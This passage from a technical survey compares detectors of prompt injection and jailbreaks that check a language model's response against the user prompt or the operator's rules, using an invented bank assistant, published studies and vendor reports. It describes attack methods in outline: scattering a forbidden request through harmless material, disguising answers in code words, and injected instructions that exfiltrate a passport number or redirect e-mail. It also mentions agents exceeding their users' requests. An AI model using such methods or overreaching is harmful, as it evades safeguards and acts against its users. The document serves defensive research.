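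For a question entirely about cards, the divergence is about 0.55 if a quarter of the answer's sentences are about cards and the rest promote investments. It is 1 if the whole answer promotes investments, and 0 if the answer stays on cards, even if its advice about them is disastrous.

Some researchers combine several distances. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) compares a question with its answer using

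$$0.4\,D_{\cos} + 0.2\,D_{\text{euc}} + 0.2\,D_{\text{angle}} + 0.2\,D_{JS},$$

where the middle terms are the straight-line distance and the angle between the embeddings. This looks like four kinds of evidence, but if the embeddings all have length one, as they often do, the cosine determines both the angle and the straight-line distance. Four-fifths of the weight would then rest on one measurement in three forms. Adding topic, language or toxicity would contribute more new information.

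*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) describes a similar-sounding detector that measures the cosine distance between a prompt containing an injection and a clean version of the same prompt. The detector does not use the response, so its results do not show whether an attack increases the distance between prompts and responses.

### The bank's baseline

To compare a similarity with its baseline, the bank can use the standardised score, which expresses a measurement as a number of standard deviations from the usual value:

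$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

Suppose the bank's staff take a few thousand old conversations they trust, set aside the refusals for now, and find that the cosine similarity between question and answer has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.08. These figures and those in the next table are invented.

| Conversation | Similarity | z |
|---|---|---|
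| A customer asks about a lost card; a hijacked answer promotes the investment site | 0.31 | −5.1 |
| A customer injects a request for a poem and gets the poem | 0.78 | +0.75 |
| A customer asks for a poem and the assistant properly declines | 0.40 | −4.0 |

The hijacked answer is more than five standard deviations below the mean, so any sensible threshold would flag it. The test misses the poem because the poem resembles the request slightly more than a typical banking answer resembles a banking question. It also flags the proper refusal.

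Converting z into a probability is unreliable because the similarities probably don't follow a bell curve. If they did, an honest answer would score as low as 0.31 less than once in a million conversations. Real traffic includes one-word messages, pasted documents and misunderstandings, all of which make very low scores more common than that. It is safer to use z to rank conversations, or to count how often honest conversations in the bank's own records scored as low.

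The same formula works for the other numerical features. For a label such as language, the bank can record how often the prompt and response differ. If the assistant switches language in only one of every 500 honest conversations, a switch deserves some attention unless the customer asked for it.

### Why each system prompt needs its own baseline

A translation bot always responds in a different language from the prompt, so all of its responses would look compromised under the bank's baseline. The bot's own baseline would instead flag a response in the same language as the prompt.

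The embedding has to suit the application as well. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the assumption behind embedding checks, which is that a faithful output should be close in meaning to its source. Researchers have tested this for translation with LaBSE and LASER, models that embed many languages in one space, and treated low similarity between a sentence and its translation as a sign that the translation was unfaithful. An embedding model trained mainly on English might place an accurate Spanish translation far from the original.

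With a suitable embedding, a translation bot should have a high and narrow baseline, because a translation has the same meaning as its source, while an answer only has to be relevant to its question. If the mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.02 (again invented), a response scoring 0.78, the same as the poem that went undetected at the bank, has a z of −7.

This also makes direct injection easier to detect than it is at the bank. A translation model that follows an instruction in the text, as in the incident that led Willison to name prompt injection, produces something other than a translation, which a narrow baseline might reveal. The rule that direct injection leaves a small gap therefore holds less reliably for applications that translate, correct or otherwise transform users' text than for those that answer users' requests.

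Other applications have their own patterns. A summariser's responses are much shorter than its prompts, and a tool that explains legal documents lowers the reading level on purpose. When an operator rewrites the system prompt, changes the model or switches to another embedding model, the old mean and standard deviation may no longer apply. The baseline records must also come from a period when nobody had tampered with the system prompt, or responses produced under the attacker's version will count as normal.

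### Vigil and LangKit

Two open-source tools from 2023 implement this comparison. One of them, Adam Swanda's security scanner Vigil, has a component that measures the distance between the embeddings of a prompt and its response. According to *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025), the underlying assumption is that malicious prompts differ noticeably more from their responses than legitimate prompts do.

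Swanda labelled Vigil an alpha version for research and listed an evaluation tool as "coming soon". In Help Net Security's *Vigil*, Swanda described the project as a demonstration of what was possible, not a tool for direct production use.

Gakh and Bahsi tested the assumption directly. They built an assistant that could list and read documents, and told it in the system prompt that it could do anything. They then collected eleven groups of 1,000 messages that made GPT-3.5 reveal this system prompt, and added 1,000 harmless messages. Vigil's scanner scored the distance between each message and its response.

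The harmless conversations scored anywhere from 0 to 1, so no threshold could separate them from the attacks. Gakh and Bahsi judged the scanner unsuitable for this purpose and excluded it when measuring Vigil's overall performance. Another Vigil scanner, a classifier that reads only the user prompt, caught 98.6% of the same attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%.

This was a hard test for the comparison. Every attack was a direct injection, in which the attacker asked for the system prompt and got it, so there was little reason to expect an unusual gap. The assistant could also discuss any subject, so the gap varied widely even in harmless conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the scanner would detect a web page hijacking a narrow banking assistant. It does count against using the scanner on a general-purpose assistant, because that much variation would hide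 most attacks of any kind.

WhyLabs released LangKit on 14 June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *WhyLabs releases open-source LangKit toolkit for monitoring large language models* (2023). LangKit's relevance score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, computed with the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2. To illustrate the score, WhyLabs pairs a question about the function of mitochondria with a reply about the Eiffel Tower. The documentation gives no error rates for the score. It warns that LangKit's separate classifier for prompt injections produces many false positives and may not suit production use.

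Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner* documents the same check in LLM Guard, another open-source toolkit, with a different embedding model and the same mitochondria example. Its sample code sets a threshold of 0.5. At the bank, that threshold would catch the hijacked answer but also flag the refusal. At the translation bot, it would let through the response that scored 0.78. The page doesn't report the scanner's accuracy, but it lists average run times of about 36 to 161 milliseconds for a very short text, depending on the machine. At that speed, an operator could score every conversation.

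Neither Vigil nor LangKit seems likely to be developed much further. Vigil's latest release was on 31 December 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *deadbits/vigil-llm* (2025). A later listing, SourcePulse's *vigil-llm by deadbits*, showed that the code had last changed a year before the listing, with no new issues or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. LangKit v0.0.35 was released on 6 November 2024, according to SourceForge's *LangKit release v0.0.35* (2024), and was still listed as the current version on the WhyLabs package page in November 2026.

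WhyLabs has closed. In January 2025 it released its monitoring platform as open source and told customers that the hosted version would run until 9 March and that it was not taking feature requests. The founders now work at Apple, according to GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition*. Anyone can still run the code, but an operator should not count on fixes.

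### What an unrelated answer proves

The mitochondria example shows that the score can distinguish two unrelated texts. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) found that success on such pairs predicts very little about success on harder ones. Sinha looked for hallucinations, statements that a model makes up, by comparing answers with the documents they were supposed to rely on rather than with user prompts. The detector combined embedding similarity with two related measures, and Sinha set its threshold to catch about 95% of the hallucinated answers.

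The detector caught 95.8% of bad answers when they were real answers swapped in from other questions, and it flagged no good ones. On a set of ChatGPT's hallucinations, which stay close to the subject, it caught 94.5% but also flagged every correct answer. Its false-positive rate was 88% on responses from six models and 50% on biographies by the older GPT-3, whose fabrications tended to stray further from the source. A larger commercial embedding model did no better on the ChatGPT set.

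Sinha then asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge the ChatGPT answers. It caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct answers. The embedding-based detector, adjusted to catch the same share of hallucinations, would have wrongly flagged about 78% of the correct answers. The errors were detectable, but not by measuring text similarity.

The swapped answers resemble an indirect injection that replaces the user's task, and the subtle hallucinations resemble a poisoned memory or a skewed system prompt. If this comparison holds, a gap detector will score very well on a test built by shuffling prompts and responses, but the score won't measure how well it detects attacks that stay on topic.

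### Semantic Divergence Metrics

*Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection* (Halperin, August 2025) presents the most detailed version of the comparison. This version was also built to detect hallucinations, not attacks. "Misalignment" in the title means that an answer does not match its prompt in meaning. Halperin's method targets confabulations, which are arbitrary responses partly or wholly unrelated to what the user supplied. That description would also fit the investment advice given to the customer with the lost card.

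An earlier method, semantic entropy, asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ from one another. Halperin's objection is that a rich question can have many good answers, so the prompt has to be part of the measurement. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Write several paraphrases of the user prompt and have the model answer each of them several times. Halperin used ten paraphrases and four answers to each, which makes 40 answers.
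2. Split all the prompts and answers into sentences and compute an embedding for each sentence.
3. Put the sentences from both sides into one pool and group similar ones into clusters. Each cluster counts as a topic.
4. For each paraphrase, calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its mix of topics and that of its answers, then average the results.
5. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between all the prompt embeddings and all the answer embeddings. If each set is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

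The third step is to cluster sentences from the prompts and answers together. A customer's sentence and the assistant's sentence about blocking a card can then land in the same cluster, while sentences about the investment site should form a cluster with no customer sentences. Clustering the prompts and answers separately would not show whether topic 2 in the questions corresponded to topic 2 in the answers.

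The fifth step does not use the clusters, so it can pick up a change in meaning that leaves the mix of topics the same. Halperin combines the two distances into one score:

$$S_H = \frac{0.7\,D_{JS}^{\text{ens}} + 0.3\,W_d}{H(P)}.$$

Here $D_{JS}^{\text{ens}}$ is the averaged topic divergence and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance. The denominator, $H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$, is the entropy of the prompts' topics, which is larger when the prompts spread over more topics. Dividing by this entropy is meant to make simple and complex prompts comparable.

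Halperin tested the score with GPT-4o on seven prompts, in one set of three and another of four.

| Task | Topic divergence | Wasserstein distance | $S_H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the Hubble Space Telescope in about 150 words | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.292 |
| Summarise *Hamlet* by theme | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.330 |
| Invent an ethical dilemma in a future society | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.592 |
| Summarise the Hubble Space Telescope in about 100 words | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.195 |
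| Compare the economists Keynes and Hayek | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.142 |
| Forecast the effects of AI on jobs | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.160 |
| Explain how quantum physics influenced Baroque music | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.110 |

The creative task scored highest, although nothing had gone wrong. The last task scored lowest. It rests on a false premise, since the physics came two centuries after the music, so any direct answer to it is a fabrication. The fabrication was consistent and stayed on the subject of the question, and Halperin concludes that the score measures stability of meaning, not truth. The same weakness would help an attacker whose material fits the user's question.

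The score also changes for reasons that have little to do with the answers. The scores for two requests to summarize the Hubble telescope differ by about 0.10, more than twice the difference between the first Hubble task and the *Hamlet* task. Part of the creative task's lead comes from the denominator. Before the division, the creative task scores 0.72 and the longer Hubble summary scores 0.56. After it, the creative task's score is twice that of the longer Hubble summary.

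Halperin chose the weights so that topic divergence would supply about 60% of the score on average, and reports that both sets of prompts led to nearly the same weights. In the table, topic divergence supplies 56% to 65% of the score for the first set, which is close to that target, but only 23% to 45% for the second, where the Wasserstein distance contributes more.

Halperin acknowledges that no fixed threshold would work for every kind of prompt. The paper also proposes a chart of response types, with $S_H$ on one axis and, on the other, the KL divergence of the answers from the prompts, which measures how much new material the model has introduced. On this chart, the shorter Hubble summary, at 0.195, counts as highly unstable and the *Hamlet* summary, at 0.330, as stable, a result no single cut-off could produce. Halperin recommends using a baseline from the application's own field, such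 as financial advice, together with examples that people have labelled.

To use the method against prompt injection, an operator would have to change what counts as the prompt, so that the program compares the answer with the user's own words. Halperin counts everything the model receives, including reference documents. If one of those documents is a web page containing the attacker's advertisement, an answer that repeats the advertisement looks faithful to the prompt. A variant that Halperin suggests for checking answers against documents would make this worse, because it leaves out the user's instructions and keeps only the documents.

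The extra computation is another obstacle, because scoring one customer's question with Halperin's settings takes 40 answers instead of the one the bank needed. If the assistant can block cards or send messages, the operator would also have to prevent the extra runs from doing so.

*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) applies semantic divergence to agents that search for information in several steps and can drift from the original question as they rewrite their own queries. The purpose is again to find confabulations. An agent that obeys an injected instruction might drift in a similar way, but the paper studies drift that occurs without one, so it cannot establish how well the two can be told apart.

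### Innocent causes of a large gap

Refusals are likely to be the most common cause of false alarms at the bank. In the invented example, suppose that one response in ten is a refusal and that refusals have a mean similarity of 0.40 and the same standard deviation as ordinary answers, 0.08. If the bank includes them in its baseline, the mean falls to 0.69 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.125. A typical refusal then has a z of −2.3 instead of −4.0, which prevents many false alarms. But the hijacked answer's z also rises from −5.1 to −3.0, much closer to those of the conversations the bank wants to ignore.

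It would be better to identify refusals first and give them their own baseline. LangKit could help, since it scores how similar a response is to a stored set of typical refusals. An operator would still have to read past the opening apology, since a response can begin by declining and then supply the attacker's material.

Creative tasks produce large gaps because the user supplies a line or two and the model writes the rest. This hardly matters at the bank, but stories and brainstorming may be a large part of ordinary use in a general-purpose assistant. A baseline that mixes them with factual questions will be wide enough to hide many of the gaps caused by a compromised prompt. Very short messages also produce large gaps. When a customer answers "yes" to the assistant's question, the next response can be correct and still share almost nothing with "yes". Comparing the response with the last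 few messages, instead of only the latest one, should help.

Hallucinations can also widen the gap, mainly when the model goes off topic. If the assistant misreads "card" and explains how to replace a graphics card, a reader may not be able to tell from the text alone whether it made a mistake or followed an injected instruction. Running the question again might help a little, because an injected instruction that is still in the model's input is more likely than a mistake to produce the same strange subject twice.

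Some mismatches come from semantic caching rather than from the model. To save time and money, many services store earlier answers and reuse one when a new question's embedding is close enough to that of an old question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that a false match returns the answer to a different question, and that attackers can cause such matches deliberately.

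A gap detector may miss this error if it uses the same embedding model as the cache. The cache reused the answer because that model placed the two questions close together, so the old answer may look about as near to the new question as it was to the old one. A different embedding model is more likely to reveal the mismatch. The bank should also log whether each response came from the model or the cache, so that staff investigating an odd answer know which to examine.

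## Classifiers trained on prompts and responses

With a hand-set distance, someone has to decide in advance which features matter and how large a gap is too large. A trained classifier learns this from examples. The bank's staff would collect past conversations and label each one compromised or ordinary, and software would then adjust a model until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible. If $p$ is the user prompt, $r$ the response and $y$ the label (1 for compromised, 0 for ordinary), the classifier outputs a probability $f(p,r)$, and training usually tries to minimise the average of

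$$-\,y\log f(p,r)-(1-y)\log\bigl(1-f(p,r)\bigr).$$

This penalty is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong.

Such a classifier could avoid both mistakes that the embedding distance made at the bank, because labelled examples can teach it that the assistant should refuse a request for a poem rather than write one. But it needs examples of attacks, while a baseline needs only ordinary conversations. Few operators have many recorded attacks, so researchers usually generate them.

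### What the classifier reads

A classifier that reads only the prompt can block an attack before the model answers. But it can't determine whether the attack would have worked, and if it is given only the user's message, it will miss an indirect injection. Harmful prompts can also look harmless. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a classifier that screened requests labeled 116 of 300 harmful ones as safe.

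The same paper argues for a check that reads only the response. The model re-reads its own output in a new context containing only that output and an instruction to look for harm, so the attacker's text can't influence the verdict. This works when the harm is visible in the response, as it is in instructions for making a weapon. A compromised system prompt may produce responses with no such visible harm. If the bank also sells investments, a paragraph of investment advice looks normal by itself, and only the question about the lost card shows that something is wrong.

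A classifier that reads both texts could catch this, but it may not actually compare them. Suppose it gives the prompt a suspicion score $g$, gives the response another score $h$, and flags the conversation if the sum exceeds a threshold $t$. Customers ask about cards ($c$) or investments ($i$), and an answer on the wrong subject indicates an attack. The classifier would have to satisfy

$$g(c)+h(i)>t,\quad g(i)+h(c)>t,\quad g(c)+h(c)\le t,\quad g(i)+h(i)\le t.$$

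Adding the first two conditions shows that the four scores total more than $2t$, but adding the last two shows that they total at most $2t$, so no choice of scores satisfies all four conditions. To detect a mismatch, the classifier needs a feature that depends on the prompt and response jointly, such as their similarity. A language model that reads both together can compute such a feature, but training does little to teach it to do so if every attack in the training data also has a suspicious prompt or a harmful response.

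### Prompts alone and responses alone

*Adversarial Prompt Detection in Large Language Models* (Ergün and Onan, 2025) describes a detector that uses "both prompt features and prompt response features", which sounds like a comparison of the two. GPT-3.5 wrote questions on ten topics, and ten language models answered them. To create attacks, the researchers added a misleading word or phrase to a question, or a misleading sentence before, inside or after it. Of the dataset's 39,648 items, 19,701 contain an altered question.

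The researchers trained eleven classifiers, from simple word-counting methods to neural networks, on three tasks: deciding whether someone had altered the question, whether the addition was a word or a sentence, and where it appeared. The input was the prompt in one scenario and the response alone in the other, which they call "prompt response".

| Task | Best accuracy from the prompt | Best accuracy from the response |
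|---|---|---|
| Altered or not | Near 100%, for ten of the eleven classifiers | 68.04% (support vector machine) |
| Word or sentence | Near 100%, for ten of the eleven classifiers | 80.59% (XGBoost) |
| Position of the addition | 98.01% (two neural networks) | 52.14% (AdaBoost) |

Even the weakest classifier, Naive Bayes, reached 90.82% on the first task when given the prompt. On the responses, the support vector machine scored 68.04%, compared with 50.3% for a classifier that labels every item unaltered. The 80.59% score overstates how well the classifier did, because its recall, apparently averaged over the two types, was only 64.63%. It had trouble recognising word-level changes.

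No classifier in the study saw a question together with its answer, so the results don't test whether comparing them helps. They also don't show that responses are poor evidence. The label describes the question, so when a model ignored the misleading sentence and answered normally, the item still counted as an attack, and no classifier could have detected it from the answer alone. Without the question, a classifier also couldn't tell when an otherwise sensible answer failed to address it.

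The near-perfect scores on prompts need similar caution. Ergün and Onan attribute them to the distinctive wording their edits left behind, and report that small variations in the edits slightly lowered one network's accuracy. Repeated prompts may also have raised the scores. Ten models answered the questions, so many prompts probably appear several times in the data, and the paper doesn't mention keeping copies of test prompts out of the training set. The attacks are also synthetic edits that mislead a model about a question, which is quite different from getting it to abandon an operator's instructions.

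### Adding the response to the prompt

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing test in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven downloadable models and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious, 2,658 came from collections of prompt injections. The final dataset has 41,944 prompt-response pairs, and no prompt appears in both the training and test data.

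The prompt's original label agreed with the judgement of the response in only 50.46% of pairs, mostly because the models answered malicious prompts safely. Only 509 prompts made at least one of the seven models comply, and 18 made all seven comply. Operators therefore can't reliably tell from the prompt whether an attack succeeded.

The researchers then trained five classifiers on whole exchanges and tested each with and without the response. They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the true-positive rate. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of cases that are harmful.

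| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, prompt and response | Precision, prompt only | Precision, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 46.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7.1% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 47.8% | 60.3% |

All five classifiers did better when given the response as well as the prompt. The size of the gain is less certain, because all five were trained on complete exchanges and then tested on prompts alone for comparison. Mishra and colleagues say that a classifier trained only on prompts might do better on that test. No test used the response alone, so the gain could also come from detecting harmful content in the response rather than from comparing the response with the prompt.

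Before this training, adding the response to the input of WildGuard, which was built to judge both prompts and responses, raised its AUPRC from 0.041 to 0.615. The same change raised the AUPRC of the DeBERTa model, a prompt injection detector, only from 0.071 to 0.076. An operator choosing an existing tool would therefore gain almost nothing by adding the response to a detector designed for prompts, unless they retrained it.

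With the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they achieved with the full response. A service could therefore stop many harmful responses partway through, but an advertisement injected at the end of a normal response would not have appeared by then.

### Checking that a classifier uses both texts

Removing or replacing one input to a two-input classifier can show what the classifier relies on. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) does this for a classifier that reads a user's query and retrieved text. That classifier does not use the model's response, but the same procedure would work for one that does.

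With only the query, the classifier caught no attacks. With only the retrieved text, it caught 98.7% of them, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%, compared with a false-positive rate of 2.6% when it had both. When the researchers paired each retrieved text with someone else's query, it still caught 99.0%, but the false-positive rate rose to 8.5%. The classifier was therefore sensitive to whether the two texts belonged together, but it could find nearly all the attacks in this dataset without comparing them. A high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a classifier can make that comparison.

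Giving a classifier the prompt as well as the response can also mislead it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, compares verdicts on responses with and without the prompt. Harmful prompts made the classifiers more likely to call a response harmful, whether or not the response was. At the bank, this bias would make a classifier more likely to call proper refusals harmful, and the embedding distance already tends to flag those.

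A classifier's results also depend on which prompt it is given with the response. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) reports a test on saved outputs from one jailbreak, which disguises a harmful request as a different task. A classifier marked 83.0% to 94.0% of the outputs as harmful, depending on the model, when given the disguised prompt with them. When given the original request instead, it marked 3.0% to 18.0% of the same outputs as harmful. Neither range is clearly correct, because the attacker's wording may have influenced the first results and the second may have missed outputs that answered the disguised task.

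### Exchange classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company wrote rules in ordinary language about what to allow, generated synthetic training examples from them, and trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways attackers got past this pair.

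In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the user has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The answer then looks harmless to a classifier that has not seen the prompt that set up the disguise.

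The researchers replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the response in small batches as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. They expected this to expose a reconstructed request once the model began to reassemble the fragments, and to make coded language easier to recognise. The prompt is useful here because it explains what the response means, whereas in the lost-card case the response is suspicious because the prompt does not explain it.

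To test the system, people tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Every row after the first in the table below describes a system that reads the exchange.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) |
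|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe of the model's activations, then a combined check | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rates of successful attacks and refusals while using 50% more computing. Finding the one attack method that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours, whereas the four such methods found under the old system took an average of 27 hours each.

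However, the testers found only 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate filters and only two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. If both systems had the same true rate of vulnerabilities per attempt and the attempts were independent, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. Adding the two later systems brings the exchange total to eight in 993,000 attempts, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference, but those systems also had newer classifiers.

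The comparison has other weaknesses. The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues do not think this mattered much. The exchange classifier was also larger than the response filter it replaced, so some of the improvement may have come from its size. However, it was just the researchers' prompt classifier run on the response as well, with no special training for exchanges, so training on complete exchanges might improve it further.

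Most of the later reductions in compute came from checking in stages. In the two-classifier version, the smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the larger one. The first stage can raise many false alarms without refusing anybody, because it only sends traffic on for a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as running the model. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, down from 0.38% for the first generation.

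None of these systems checks for a compromised system prompt. They would allow the investment advice and the pancake recipe, since neither helps anyone build a weapon, and their error rates don't measure how well a detector would work at the bank. But the reason for reading both the prompt and the response still applies. A customer could tell the bank's assistant to write a forbidden answer in banking vocabulary, and a classifier that saw only the response might miss it. The bank could also use the method of generating training examples from written rules, because it has plenty of rules and few recorded attacks. Checking in stages would make it practical to run a comparison that needs a lot of computation.

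### Hiding the attacker's text from the classifier

In an indirect injection, if an exchange classifier sees the web page or e-mail that carries the attack, the attacker's text could influence the classifier as well as the model, or make the hijacked response look reasonable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers that see different parts of the exchange, including one that never sees the retrieved material.

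In the test, the attacker plants instructions in data that Gemini 2.0 retrieves for a user, aiming to make the model create a calendar event containing the user's passport number. Three automated search methods were used to find wording that makes the attack succeed. Without any defence, the best wording from each method succeeded 96.8% to 100% of the time. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded with a classifier in place, over the three search methods. Fixed attacks use wording found against the undefended model, while adaptive attacks use wording found with the defence switched on.

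| Classifier | What it reads | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which flags improbable text | Retrieved material | 65.4–99.8% | 62.4–75.0% |
| Self-reflection, in which Gemini judges the exchange | Retrieved material and response | 18.0–44.2% | 26.0–66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Retrieved material and response | 0.4–68.2% | 5.0–14.8% |
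| User instruction classifier | User prompt and response | 0.2–0.4% | 0–3.0% |

The user instruction classifier directly tests the comparison of prompts with responses, and it was the strongest of the four classifiers. A separate language model receives only the user's request and Gemini's output, and judges whether the output is plausible given the request, which requires more than checking that the two share a topic. Like the self-reflection and retrieved data classifiers, it is a prompted model, so it relies on a language model's general knowledge rather than on labelled exchanges.

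The attack was close to the easiest kind for this method to detect, because few requests would lead an assistant to put a passport number in a calendar event. Shi and colleagues give a harder example, in which a user asks the model to forward work e-mails to a work account and an injected instruction changes the recipient. The user did ask for forwarding, so the classifier may let the action through. An attacker could also try to make the model write an action that contains instructions to the classifier, but this requires manipulating the model first and then the classifier.

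The paper does not report how often the user instruction classifier flags harmless actions. This is a serious gap, because a classifier that flagged every action would stop every attack. The researchers did measure false alarms for the other classifiers, in an earlier experiment with Gemini 1.5 on 10,000 summaries of harmless spam e-mails. The retrieved data classifier flagged 82.1% of them with the smaller version of Gemini and 31.1% with the larger one. Self-reflection flagged none with the smaller version and 2% with the larger. It caught 65.1% to 88.4% of attacks on the smaller version and 98.7% to 100% on the larger. The researchers attribute the retrieved data classifier's false alarms to its underlying model, which had been trained to detect unsafe content, because spam can resemble such content.

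The adaptive figures may also understate the risk. Against the retrieved data classifier, one search method's fixed wording succeeded 68.2% of the time, but no adaptive attack succeeded more than 14.8% of the time. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use the fixed wording, so the defence should be judged by the higher of the two success rates. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search a poor signal to follow without being any harder to beat. A better search might therefore succeed more often against the user instruction classifier too.

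### From research to working agents

Google later added a similar check to Chrome, which Parker (2025) describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A model called the User Alignment Critic examines each action that the browser's agent proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. Parker gives no error rates.

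In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action without asking the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines the actions it flagged.

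On 10,000 real actions by employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different.

Anthropic also compared versions of the classifier with different inputs. The version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. So the user prompt helped mainly by preventing false alarms, since it showed which risky actions had a good reason.

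In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's request too broadly. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" is related to overwriting a project's shared history but does not authorise an agent to do it. The classifier could miss an injected action that is close to the user's task for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports further tests. Researchers inserted one dangerous command into the approval requests of each of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. On attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the setting the agent was working in.

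Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 indirect injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the safeguards off. The classifier had almost nothing to catch, so this result is poor evidence of how much it helped.

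## Checking the response against the instructions it should have followed

If a customer of the bank injects a request for a poem and gets one, the response matches the user prompt well. A reader can detect the fault only by comparing the poem with the system prompt.

A three-way check automates that reading. A second language model, the judge, receives the system prompt, the user prompt and the response, and assesses whether the response complies with the system prompt and whether it does what the user asked. Together, the two results suggest whose instructions the response followed.

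| | Does what the user asked | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the system prompt | Ordinary answer | Proper refusal or honest mistake |
| Breaks the system prompt | Follows the user against the operator | Probably follows a third source |

The poem broke the bank's rules but did what the customer asked, so the assistant obeyed the customer over the bank. A polite refusal follows the bank's rules instead of the customer's request, which is how the assistant should behave. A gap detector checks only whether the response matches the request, so it passed the poem and flagged the refusal. If a customer asks about a lost card and gets investment advice that the bank's rules exclude, the response follows neither the rules nor the request, and staff should look for a web page or stored note that might have supplied the instruction.

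The top-left cell can still contain attacks. For example, if an answer about savings recommends the attacker's site, it still addresses the question and stays on a permitted topic, so the judge will pass it unless the bank has a rule about which products the assistant may recommend.

The judge also needs a definition of following an instruction, and benchmarks that use judges to score attacks provide detailed ones. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a response that quotes, translates, warns about or refuses an injected instruction has not followed it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) counts any step towards carrying out the injected instruction, even an unsuccessful one, and scores the user's own task separately. A judge prompt in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) allows extra explanation of the requested answer but not a second, independent task. The bank could adopt all of these rules, but its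 judge has a harder job than the one in *BrowseSafe++* because it isn't told whether there was an injection, whereas the *BrowseSafe++* judge receives the injected instruction along with the response.

### Judges that read the operator's rules

Anthropic's exchange classifiers are trained to detect a fixed kind of harm. Other guard models receive the operator's rules with each conversation, so the bank could change its policy without retraining anything. *DynaGuard* (2025) contains a prompt for an older guard model, WildGuard, that comes close to the full three-way check. WildGuard is given a policy, a user's request and a response, and is prompted to judge whether the policy applies to the request and whether the response is a refusal or violates the policy, as two separate judgments.

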